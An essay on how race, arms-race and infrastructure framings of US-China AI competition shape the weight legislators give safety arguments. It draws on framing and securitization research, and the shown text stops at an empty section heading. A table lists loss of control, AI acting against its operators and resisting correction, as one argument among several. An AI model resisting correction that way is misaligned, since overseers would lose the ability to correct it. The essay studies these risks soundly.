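# How the framing of AI competition affects which safety arguments decision-makers find credible

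## Race, arms race and infrastructure: three descriptions of AI competition

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, compete to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People describe this competition as a race that somebody will win, an arms race between hostile powers, or the building of infrastructure that a society will come to depend on. Legislators and officials often hear arguments about the dangers of AI alongside one of these descriptions, which may make the arguments easier or harder to accept. Two fields of research bear on how this could happen. Scholars of political communication study how the presentation of an issue affects opinion, and some scholars of international relations study how governments come to treat an issue as a matter of security.

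Mandatory testing before release is a convenient measure to start from because the U.S. Congress has had a concrete version of it since September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Anyone who released a system without doing so would owe at least $1 million per day of violation. The bill would not require developers to pass the tests. Newer proposals are stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three under consideration in December 2026, each of which would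 let the government block a dangerous model.

Now suppose the tests take three months and three senators explain the bill to their colleagues. The first describes AI competition as a race. He says American and Chinese developers are competing for the same prize, the winner will keep most of it, and the bill gives away three months of the lead. The second describes an arms race. She asks what the Chinese military could do in those three months with a system that American forces do not yet have, and whether an adversary could turn an untested American model against its owners. The third compares AI to the electricity grid. He says hospitals and banks will run on these systems, so three months of inspection is an ordinary part of building something that has to work every day.

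The bill, its tests, its fine and the chance that a given model does harm are the same in all three speeches. The speeches differ in the meaning they give the three months, the opponent the listener pictures, and the outcome that would count as failure. Each speaker can stay close to the bill's own wording, which lists risks to "economic competitiveness", "weaponization by a foreign adversary" and threats to the reliability of critical infrastructure.

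### What a frame is

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others in the background. Scholars have never agreed on one definition. Druckman (2001) lists several, including the sociologist Erving Goffman's, in which frames are the basic elements from which people build their sense of a situation, and another in which frames are principles of selection, emphasis and presentation. Goffman's frames are in people's heads, whereas selection and presentation happen in texts such as speeches or newspapers. The definition above follows the textual usage because an experimenter can vary only the text.

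*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) sets out the standard distinction between two kinds of framing. Equivalence frames put the same fact in different words, such as saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third oppose it. Emphasis frames bring up different aspects of one issue, as when one politician talks about what homelessness does to children and another about what it costs the emergency services. Race, arms race and infrastructure are metaphorical emphasis frames. Almost all the evidence on the framing of AI competition concerns emphasis frames, which are also the most common kind in research on political framing. They made up about nine in ten of the frames in a 2018 review of experiments by Brugman and a colleague.

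Some researchers would rather drop emphasis frames altogether. They argue that when two texts bring up different aspects of an issue, nobody can tell a framing effect from the effect of putting a consideration into someone's mind. Brugman reports the reply that politicians do emphasise different aspects of an issue, so experiments on equivalent wordings alone would leave out most political argument. Wordings treated as equivalent can also convey different things, since a speaker who chooses "two-thirds in favour" hints at which side she is on.

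The reply seems good enough to justify studying emphasis frames, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from the results. Someone who cares less about testing after reading about Chinese military AI has been influenced by the text, but she may have learned something new from it and changed her mind reasonably.

### The three frames compared

| | Race frame | Arms-race frame | Infrastructure frame |
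|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The main prize, which goes to whoever finishes first | The nation's own security | Reliable service for everyone who depends on AI |
| Who the opponent is | A competitor, usually China | A hostile state whose gain is a threat | Nobody in particular; the enemy is breakdown |
| What counts as success | Finishing first | Military strength that the other side cannot overtake | Wide use with few failures |
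| What delay costs | Part of the lead, perhaps for good | A period of vulnerability | Later benefits, to set against the cost of faulty building |

The race frame depends heavily on the idea of a prize that cannot be shared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of a narrative that has taken hold in the United States. In the most extreme version, the prize is world dominance, which some writers expect to go to the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

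The word "infrastructure" is used in two senses in AI policy. In October 2026 a White House task force on AI commissioned a report on the technology's risks, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists "cybersecurity and critical infrastructure" among the report's subjects. Here infrastructure means existing power stations and networks, which AI could endanger. In the infrastructure frame, AI is itself the infrastructure that people rely on. The two senses overlap when a hospital cannot work without its AI system, but a politician can worry about hackers attacking the grid without thinking of AI as infrastructure.

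Real speakers also mix the frames. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States must win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power". He calls the competition a race, but his reasons for winning it include the military advantage sought in an arms race. The columns of the table are therefore ideal types, which experimenters can isolate but speechwriters generally combine.

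### Why scholars separate "AI race" from "AI arms race"

Scholars still distinguish between these terms, although usage is mixed. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with policy documents, and traces "AI cold war" to a magazine article of October 2018. It groups that phrase with "AI arms race" and separates both from "AI race" and "AI competition". The main reason is securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. A company can lose a race to a competitor without anyone concluding that the competitor is a danger to the country. The phrase "cold war" also evokes military imagery and a comparison to the US-Soviet conflict.

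Another objection to "arms race" is more literal. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. They also agree that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

"Race" and "arms race" suggest different mechanisms. In a patent race, competitors are uncertain how far away the invention is, and arriving first brings an advantage. An arms race involves a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe, and the rival responds. It need not have a finish line. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2022 model of technology races that combines both mechanisms. It also cites work on the space race, where much of the competition was over prestige.

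Even scholars' labels may not match the words politicians used. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the "arms race narrative", yet one of its leading examples is Senator Ted Cruz talking in 2025 about outracing China in innovation, with no mention of weapons. By the definitions above, that is the race frame. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because the responses of people who read about economic rivalry don't show how they would have responded to a text about military rivalry.

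### Belief, support and attention

A safety argument is credible to the extent that a decision-maker treats it as true and important enough to act on. Decision-makers here are legislators, officials and heads of government, and also voters insofar as they constrain the others. Researchers cannot measure credibility directly, so they infer it from whether people believe a risk is real, whether they support a policy against it, and how much attention they give the risk.

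Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails. Many people must therefore want guardrails without expecting AI to make their lives worse.

All three diverged in Washington in September 2026. Several current and former employees of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly said they feared their companies' products might endanger humanity. Attention rose at once. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported new cross-party efforts within a week, and Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, so they evidently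 believed it was real. OpenAI itself asked Congress to require evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

The politicians who could have brought about a law did not support one. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and wrote in the same post that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

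Yet on September 29 he published an accord in which six companies made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). So within about two weeks he publicly denied a risk and backed a mild measure against it. The denial may not show what he believed, because a politician may call a risk false when he dislikes the proposed remedy. Still, the safety argument would have seemed to be winning that month if judged only by attention, but getting nowhere if judged only by laws. The stricter bills that Hashim and colleagues describe came more than two months later.

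### What a survey experiment can show

An episode like this cannot show what effect the framing had, because the hacking incidents, the employees' warnings and an approaching election all came at about the same time. An ordinary poll has a similar weakness. If it finds that people who talk about a race are less keen on testing, that may be because they already disliked regulation.

A survey experiment avoids the difficulty by randomly assigning people, say 1,000 of them, to two groups. The treatment group reads a paragraph that describes AI competition as a race, and the control group reads a neutral paragraph about AI, or nothing. Everyone then answers the same question about mandatory testing. Because assignment is random, the groups will be alike on average in party, age and opinion of China, and the text will be the only systematic difference between them.

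The treatment effect is the average difference between the two groups' answers. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of the control group and 62 percent of the race group support testing, the effect is minus 8 percentage points. The groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the estimate has a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, the margin is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be a drop of 2 to 14 points.

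Such a number is easy to misread. It is an average, so minus 8 could mean that half the respondents dropped by 16 points and the rest did not change. It is also relative to what the control group read. If a race text and an infrastructure text have opposite effects, the race text will seem to have a larger effect when compared with the infrastructure text than when compared with no text. The number also covers only one outcome, and a text may lower support for testing without changing belief in the danger. Attention is particularly hard to study with a questionnaire, which itself draws respondents' attention to the subject, so researchers mostly look for it in hearings, bills and news coverage.

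### Whether a frame is accurate

A frame's effect on opinion does not show whether the frame is accurate. The hypothetical 8-point effect would be the same size whether or not China was racing. Finding out whether China is racing requires breaking the frame into separate claims and checking each one.

One claim in the race frame is that the other side is racing too, but Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Another is that the winner keeps the prize. They note that analysts disagree about this, with some expecting espionage to make any lead short-lived. Part of what the arms-race frame implies is better supported. Sources cited by He and Heeks describe the Chinese military's shift towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare" and large Pentagon contracts with American technology companies. The critics in their review respond that Americans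 have often overestimated their rivals, as with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, two supposed Soviet advantages that U.S. officials based policy on before learning that they did not exist.

A description's accuracy can also change over time. In the earlier version of their review, Heeks and He (2024) report the argument that American and Chinese talk of AI as a security threat is self-reinforcing, with each government treating the other's language as a reason for its own. If so, "arms race" could describe AI competition poorly when officials first adopt the term and fairly well some years later, partly because they adopted it.

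## How a frame changes the weight given to a safety argument

Two senators can agree about everything a safety test would do and still disagree about requiring it, because one worries more about accidents and the other about China. Someone who wants to change a senator's vote can therefore try to change either what she believes about the test or which of its consequences she cares about most. In *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997) argued that a frame can change an opinion by changing how much a belief matters, whereas persuasion, as researchers had traditionally understood it, works by changing the belief itself.

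### The expectancy-value model

Researchers usually make this idea precise with the expectancy-value model, which Chong and Druckman also adopted in their 2007 review *Framing Theory*. In the model, a person's attitude to a proposal is the sum of her evaluations of its consequences, each multiplied by a weight:

A = Σ v(i) × w(i)

Here A is the attitude, v(i) is how good or bad she thinks the proposal is on consideration i, and w(i) is how much that consideration counts when she forms her opinion. Her beliefs affect v, so if she comes to think that a test would prevent twice as many accidents, its value on that consideration goes up. A pure framing effect changes w but not v. The formula is useful for keeping track of what a speech might have changed, though nobody supposes that legislators do this sum in their heads.

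Chong and Druckman list three conditions that affect whether a consideration influences a person's opinion. It has to be available, meaning the person already understands it and has it in memory; accessible, meaning it comes to mind at the time; and applicable, meaning the person finds it relevant to the question. A legislator who has never heard that thieves can copy an AI model will give theft no weight until somebody explains it. Once she knows, a news story about hacking may bring it to mind. But if the bill is about software that screens job applicants, she may still decide that theft is irrelevant.

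Frames could work through any of these, but one well-known experiment suggests that relevance matters more than what comes to mind. It used a case Druckman mentions, a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently when they hear about it as a free speech issue than as a public safety issue. In the experiment, reported in another of their 1997 articles, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed participants news stories with one emphasis or the other. The stories did not detectably change how readily the relevant ideas came to mind, but they did change how important participants thought public order was.

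### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a senator is considering a bill that would require a 60-day test of any powerful model before it is released. The test would include a check on how well the developer protects the model from theft. She rates each consequence of the test from −5 to +5. The columns on the right show the weights she uses after hearing a speech that either doesn't mention competition or uses one of the three frames.

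| Consideration | Value | No competition frame | Race | Arms race | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | +4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delay against a rival | −5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Protection from theft | +3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Attitude to the test** | | **+1.9** | **−2.0** | **−0.4** | **+1.5** |

For the race speech, the sum is (4 × 0.2) − (5 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.1) = −2.0. She goes from supporting the test to opposing it, although her beliefs about what it would do haven't changed. She opposes the test less after the arms-race speech than after the race speech because she cares more about theft, which would put the model in an enemy's hands. That ordering depends on the numbers, since a senator who was more frightened of the Chinese military could easily give the delay as much weight as in the race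 column.

The infrastructure total is slightly lower than the total with no competition frame. This senator already gave half her weight to accidents, so comparing AI to the electricity grid doesn't make her care more about them, but it makes her think about cost. The infrastructure speech therefore seems to help the bill compared with the race speech, but to harm it slightly compared with the neutral one.

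The weights in each column add up to 1, so the example assumes that caring more about one thing means caring less about something else. The senator's opposition doesn't depend on this assumption. If the race speech raised the weight on delay to 0.6 and left the other weights at their original levels, her total would still be negative, at −0.6.

### Changing weights and changing beliefs

Now suppose the bill's sponsors tell the senator that the rival has to follow the same rule. Each side loses 60 days, so the gap stays the same and the value of the delay goes from −5 to 0. Even with the race weights, her total is now +1.0. She still cares most about the race, but she no longer believes the test would hurt her side's chances.

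She does have to believe the rival will comply. If she gives this probability p, the expected value of the delay is −5 × (1 − p), and her total with the race weights is 1 − 3 × (1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than two-thirds. At even odds her total is −0.5, and she still opposes the test. A supporter of testing should therefore spend a lot of time explaining to someone with these weights how each side could check the other's compliance.

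Better evidence about accidents would help much less. With the race weights, an extra point on accidents adds 0.2 to the total, whereas an extra point on delay adds 0.6. Even if she gave the test's effect on accidents the highest value on her scale, +5, her total would rise only from −2.0 to −1.8. So she can fully accept that AI is dangerous and that testing would help, and still vote against the bill.

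Someone who sees only her vote or her stated support cannot tell whether her weights or her beliefs changed. The arms-race speech brings her to −0.4 by changing her weights. A different speech could also bring her to −0.4 with her original weights, by convincing her that hurried government tests would cause slightly more accidents than they prevented (a value of −0.6). Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking separately what people believe and what they consider important.

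When they do, they tend to find some of each. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, proposed that framing changes both the importance of considerations and their content, through two separate processes whose mix depends on the listener. In his experiment, both processes affected people who were moderately aware of politics or had weak political values. If this is also true of AI, a race speech would often change v and w together, and the clean separation in the example would be rare.

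### Predictions for six safety arguments

The model doesn't specify which weights a frame will change. To predict that, we need to know the content of the frame, especially what counts as success and what would be lost through delay. We would expect an argument to gain weight when the harm it describes would count as failure under the frame, and to lose weight when acting on it would use up something especially valuable under the frame, such as time. When both conditions apply, the prediction is unclear.

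| Argument | Race frame | Arms-race frame | Infrastructure frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: outsiders could steal a powerful model | Unclear: theft could cost the lead, but security work takes time | Gains: theft would arm an enemy | Loses: theft need not interrupt the service |
| Misuse: people could use AI to do harm, such as building a biological weapon | Loses | Gains if the user is a foreign enemy, otherwise loses | Gains for attacks on essential services |
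| Loss of control: AI could act against its operators and resist correction | Loses: it seems remote next to defeat | Unclear: a disobedient weapon is dangerous, but so is a late one | Unclear: it gains only as a cause of breakdowns |
| Reliability: AI could fail in ordinary use | Loses | Gains for military systems, loses for civilian ones | Gains most |
| Unfair treatment: AI could discriminate against some people | Loses | Loses | Gains: everybody depends on the service |
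| Slowing down: development is too fast to be safe | Loses most | Loses | Little change: more time to inspect, but later benefits |

The entries for slowing down and for reliability are the most certain. If reading about a race didn't make people less willing to slow down, or reading about infrastructure didn't make them care more about reliability, it would be hard to see what effect the frames had. The entry for theft in a race is the least certain. The invented senator gave theft less weight after the race speech because delay took up so much of her attention, but a speech that dwelt on Chinese espionage could lead her to give it more.

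An argument can also gain weight without helping the measure its supporters want, because the same argument can favour one safety measure and count against another. A senator who worries more about theft might vote for stricter security at AI companies but object to outside testers because they would need access to the models. The table covers only the arguments. Experiments on the public and on legislators have tested only some of these predictions.

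### What limits framing

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing effects were also small in the more realistic studies, in which people encountered competing frames. Both limits matter for AI policy because voting on a bill is behaviour, and a legislator who hears that AI is a race will usually also hear from somebody who disagrees.

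The example helps explain why competition between frames has this result. If the senator heard both the race speech and the infrastructure speech and settled on weights halfway between them, her total would be −0.25, which is close to indifference. But competing frames may not balance so evenly. In experiments on competing frames, also published in 2007, Chong and Druckman found that a frame's strength, meaning how persuasive people found it, mattered more than how often they heard it.

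A long public argument may have a similar effect. Beach studied the 2022 referendum in which Danes voted on whether to end their country's opt-out from European Union defence policy. A survey experiment exposed voters to arguments at the start of the campaign and again at the end. Arguments about what Denmark stood to lose swayed voters at first but had less effect by the end, apparently because voters had by then heard enough other information and arguments. The subject was security policy, which makes the case more relevant to the arms-race frame than most. However, a referendum campaign forces both sides to address the same question for weeks, and most AI bills get far less attention.

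Listeners also consider who is speaking. In another 2001 article, *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman gave participants framed statements from sources they found more or less credible, and the frames changed opinions only when the source was credible. A general who warns of an arms race may therefore shift more opinions than an AI company's lobbyist who uses the same words, particularly if the listener suspects the company just wants to avoid regulation.

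Prior views limit how much framing can change a decision. When the weights add up to 1, the total is an average of the values, so it can't fall outside their range. A senator who thinks every consequence of a test is bad will oppose it whatever anyone emphasises, and one who thinks every consequence is good will support it. Only someone who sees both good and bad in the test can change sides because the weights change. The legislators most open to framing on AI should therefore be the ambivalent ones, who already accept some safety arguments and also worry about China.

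Sometimes people follow their party's position instead of weighing the considerations themselves. A loyal Republican who read President Trump's September post on AI and China could learn where the party's leader stood without thinking much about either subject. Political scientists call such a signal a partisan cue. These cues make real political speech awkward to use in experiments, because if participants read a quotation from the president about winning the race and then become less keen on testing, the cause could be the race framing or the fact that the president used it.

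It is less clear how long framing effects last. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, reports 20 survey experiments in which people, regardless of ideology, changed their views slightly in the direction of the information they received. Most of these changes lasted for some time. The *Online Appendix for: The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* estimates that, at a second survey, information favouring capital punishment kept 85 percent of its effect on support and 96 percent of its effect on a related belief. Information favouring a higher minimum wage kept 74 percent of its effect on support for an increase, but only 54 percent of its effect on the amount people wanted.

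Changes in what people believe might last longer than changes in the weight they give a consideration, since people can remember a fact after they stop thinking about a speech. The capital punishment figures differ in that direction, but the gap between 85 and 96 percent is well within the margin of error. These treatments also supplied information, so they are weak evidence about how long a change of emphasis would last.

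Participants in most experiments cannot choose what they read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper let some people choose their own information in a framing experiment over time on health care policy. Those people tended to keep the opinion they had formed from the first frame they saw and to reject later ones. So an effect that fades in an ordinary experiment might persist in someone who hears early on that AI is a race and then seeks out news that supports that view. This could give an advantage to whoever describes a new technology first.

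### Whether emphasis frames are only new information

The earlier objection to emphasis frames is that they may change v in the model. A speaker who describes an AI race may mention that Chinese developers are only a few months behind, which makes the delay from a 60-day test look worse to anyone who didn't know that. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar raise a version of this objection in *The end of framing as we know it* (2016), and add that the concept of framing now overlaps with persuasion and several other media effects. They urge scholars to abandon the general term "framing".

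In a 2015 working paper, Leeper and Slothuus argued that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. Equivalence frames offer a cleaner test because they present the same information in different words. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman used them to describe real social problems and policies. People expressed more concern about a problem when they read the same statistic in negative terms, but their support for a policy did not change with whether the text described it as reducing bad outcomes or increasing good ones. This doesn't settle the question for AI, because describing AI as a race and describing it as an electricity grid are not two ways of stating the same fact.

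Nelson and colleagues based their reply on who responds to frames. New information should have the largest effect on people who know little about an issue. A change of emphasis only works if people already have the relevant considerations in memory, so it can affect the well informed too. Nelson and colleagues tested whether the effect of framing depends on how sophisticated the audience is, and concluded from the results that framing was distinct from ordinary persuasion.

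Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take a different view in a review of the psychology of framing. They accept that differently framed messages communicate different information, and regard framing effects as a sensible response to that information. Some of it is social. If a colleague who knows a lot about AI spends her whole speech on China, a senator can reasonably infer that she thinks China is the main issue, and may therefore give it more weight. The change in weight is then itself a response to information, so the two are less distinct than they would have to be for the objection to hold.

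The objection seems right about many experiments, in which the treatment text contains facts that the control text lacks, but it doesn't show that weights never change. An experimenter could avoid much of the problem by giving both groups the same facts about Chinese AI, testing whether they had understood them, and then varying the emphasis. Any remaining effect would be hard to attribute to new facts about China.

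Which account is right matters in Congress, because members who work on AI have already heard about Chinese competition many times. If speeches about the AI race work by informing people, they should have little effect on these members and a larger effect on voters who are new to the subject. If they work by changing how much weight people give to what they already know, even a senator who knows the arguments well might vote differently after hearing one.

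## How an issue becomes a matter of security

A senator who worries more about China after hearing a speech can still ask what a bill costs, bargain over her vote and change her mind next year. When governments believe the country's survival is at stake, they sometimes set aside the ordinary rules that let her do this. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how this happens in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the main statement of securitization theory. Scholars call them and their colleagues the Copenhagen School.

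### From a warning to exceptional measures

Securitization starts with a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general. The speaker warns that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is traditionally the state but can be all of humanity, and says that the danger is urgent and ordinary procedures can't deal with it. If an audience accepts the warning, the speaker gains permission for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of a law.

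The warning alone is only a "securitizing move". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission was the speaker, Congress was the audience and the program was the exceptional measure. The recommendation remains only a securitizing move unless Congress agrees to it.

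The Copenhagen School calls the warning a speech act, an act performed by speaking. E-International Relations quotes the 1998 book's comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. A minister who calls AI a matter of national survival is both describing AI and asking for the right to handle it differently.

An issue can become a matter of security even if the threat is not real. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) begins with President George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. However, warnings that persuade people can also be about real threats.

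In the expectancy-value model, a listener who accepts that survival is at stake puts nearly all her weight on survival. If the invented senator put all her weight on the delay relative to a rival, her attitude to the 60-day test would fall to −5, and no evidence about accidents could raise it. Securitization can also change who decides. If the president treats AI as a defence program and settles the matter with a few officials, the senator might never get to consider the test.

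### Why the audience and the context matter

Buzan and his co-authors wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they said little about who the audience is. Thierry Balzacq and other scholars have since tried to fill that gap. Balzacq argues that the outcome depends on the audience and the context, whereas in the original theory, the word "security" has a good deal of power of its own. On his view, a warning about Chinese AI that fails in a quiet year might succeed in the week after a cyberattack.

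There may be several audiences, and they can disagree. Balzacq and colleagues describe Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but Parliament's formal support was enough. They call an audience with the power to authorise action the "enabling audience". The distinction is useful for AI too. The Quinnipiac poll on guardrails measured moral support, while the Speaker of the House has a large say in whether a guardrail bill gets a vote.

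### When the threatened thing is humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization on a scale larger than a single state. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines four candidates from earlier research: the Cold War, opposition to nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (2009) gives two reasons why claims on this scale succeed less easily than claims about a nation. States find it easy to present one another as threats, and a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. For example, a defence minister can ask a national parliament for money, but no equivalent body acts for humanity.

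Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in March 2023, used this idea in a theory of why states often do too little about dangers that could kill everyone. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three main case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014).

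In his explanation, the great powers have to agree because no world authority can act for humanity. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. One is that the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. The other is that a rival with the technology threatens the nation, so the nation should get ahead. If the second account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the technology, and their efforts to get ahead make agreement harder.

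Sears thought three conditions affected which account wins: how stable the distribution of power is among states, how much influence each account's supporters have at home and where their interests lie, and what political leaders personally believe about threats. Great powers are therefore not bound to fail, and Sears found cases in which they agreed. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the dangers that the great powers accepted as existential and as grounds for extraordinary action. The failures it lists include international control of atomic energy, climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI.

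Belfield, a researcher on existential risk who had hoped to work with Sears, questions this scorecard. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and built the largest biological weapons program in history, so the convention is an odd case to count as a success. Sears also left out the superpowers' limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which look like a success. With so few cases, one or two such changes matter a lot. The verdict on AI is also early, since Sears died about ten weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and most governments had barely considered the question.

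Another difficulty is that Sears defines macrosecuritization failure partly by its result, that states do not do enough to remove the danger, so failure is dangerous by definition. The claim that national-security language causes failure is worth testing, but to test it we have to identify the language before we know how the case ended.

### Two claims about AI with the same form

"A rival's AI threatens the nation" and "AI threatens humanity" are both claims about survival that can justify exceptional measures. They differ on who or what is dangerous, so the measures they can justify also differ.

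| | A rival's AI threatens the nation | AI threatens humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The nation and its allies | Everyone |
| Source of the danger | The rival who gets advanced AI first | The technology itself |
| Who has to accept the claim | One government | All the leading AI powers |
| Exceptional measure | A national project to win, with tight secrecy | A joint limit or halt that each side can check |
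| Effect of slowing down | More danger | Less danger |

The best-known example of the national claim is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take charge of development in what he called "the Project". He most feared that China or another adversary would steal the weights of an AI that could do AI research, just before such systems started to improve very quickly. The essay contains the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. The national claim is still common in Washington, where the think tank CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious national security challenges for the United States.

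A critic who applied Sears's theory to the essay soon after it appeared thought that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. The critic argued that if AGI turns out to be even more expensive than Aschenbrenner expected, only a huge government project could build it, and no government would pay for one unless it already believed its survival was at stake. So if nobody persuades governments of that threat, AGI will arrive later, and they will give up less by agreeing to wait. The argument is clever because it uses Aschenbrenner's own picture of AGI, but it depends on AGI being that expensive. Companies competing for customers already pay for much of the work, whether or not governments believe their survival is at stake.

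The two also disagree about what the United States would do with a lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead would give researchers time to work on safety, and that they might need only months to make superintelligence follow its operators' intentions. The critic doubted that a government that had started the Project to survive would pause to use that time, since the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. The critic seems too pessimistic, because officials who fear losing control of a weapon have their own reason to wait. But Aschenbrenner did not explain what would make them do so.

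Both accounts carry a risk of war. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage even over a nuclear-armed country. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have a reason to attack American data centers before the system was ready, a danger that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also raise. The critic concluded that states afraid of such an attack might prefer to negotiate. But a joint halt needs a second government's consent. Like the invented senator, an American president who doubted that China would comply could accept that AI threatens humanity and still choose to race.

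The two claims sometimes support the same measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government might make AI companies guard their model weights purely to keep them from China, which would also keep them from terrorists. It might also require limits on what models can do in biology because it fears an attack on its own people, which would make everybody else safer too. They add that the United States gave up its biological weapons out of national self-interest, before states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. These examples are a serious problem for a strong version of Sears's argument. National-security language seems most harmful when governments fear a rival's progress, and much less harmful when they fear misuse or an accident that both sides have reason to prevent.

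### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which kinds of security language Americans use about AI. They collected 25 texts, including official reports, statements by scientists and news articles, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "adversary" and "regulation". They sorted the texts into three groups. Threat language identifies a danger to survival, often an enemy, and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language concerns conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. The language of ordinary politics treats an issue as something to weigh against other goods and compromise on. Only two texts fell into this last group.

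Official texts differed in how much they focused on regulation and militarization. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 percent of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6 percent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3 percent concerned regulation and 10.7 percent concerned militarization. The report mentioned China 696 times. Across all the texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once.

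The paper attributes this mainly to institutions having different jobs, which is plausible, since a commission on national security will naturally write about the military. It also considers whether the president's party matters, but leaves the question open. Most of the threat language dates from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but one of Trump's 2020 orders uses language closer to Biden's.

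Some of their sorting is debatable. They count the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat language, although its single sentence contains the word "risk", not "threat", and proposes no particular measure. More importantly, they studied what speakers said and not how audiences responded, so by the Copenhagen School's definition they have evidence of securitizing moves but not of securitization.

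The paper recommends risk management over threat language. Warnings about an enemy let governments bypass normal decision-making, draw money towards a few strategic interests and keep people in a state of crisis. Risk management allows long-term planning, and other countries can join in more easily because nobody has called them the enemy. But it also creates a vague and permanent sense of insecurity, so the paper favours eventually moving AI into ordinary politics. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers have to do, and the paper argues that this doesn't need securitization to justify it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill seems to belong in the same category, but government control of every AI system above a certain level of ability would not.

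This is a sensible position, but the study does not show that risk language leads to better policy, because it did not compare what happened after each kind of text. Policy made through ordinary politics is also easy to reverse. For example, a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on AI risks.

### How Chinese authorities securitized AI

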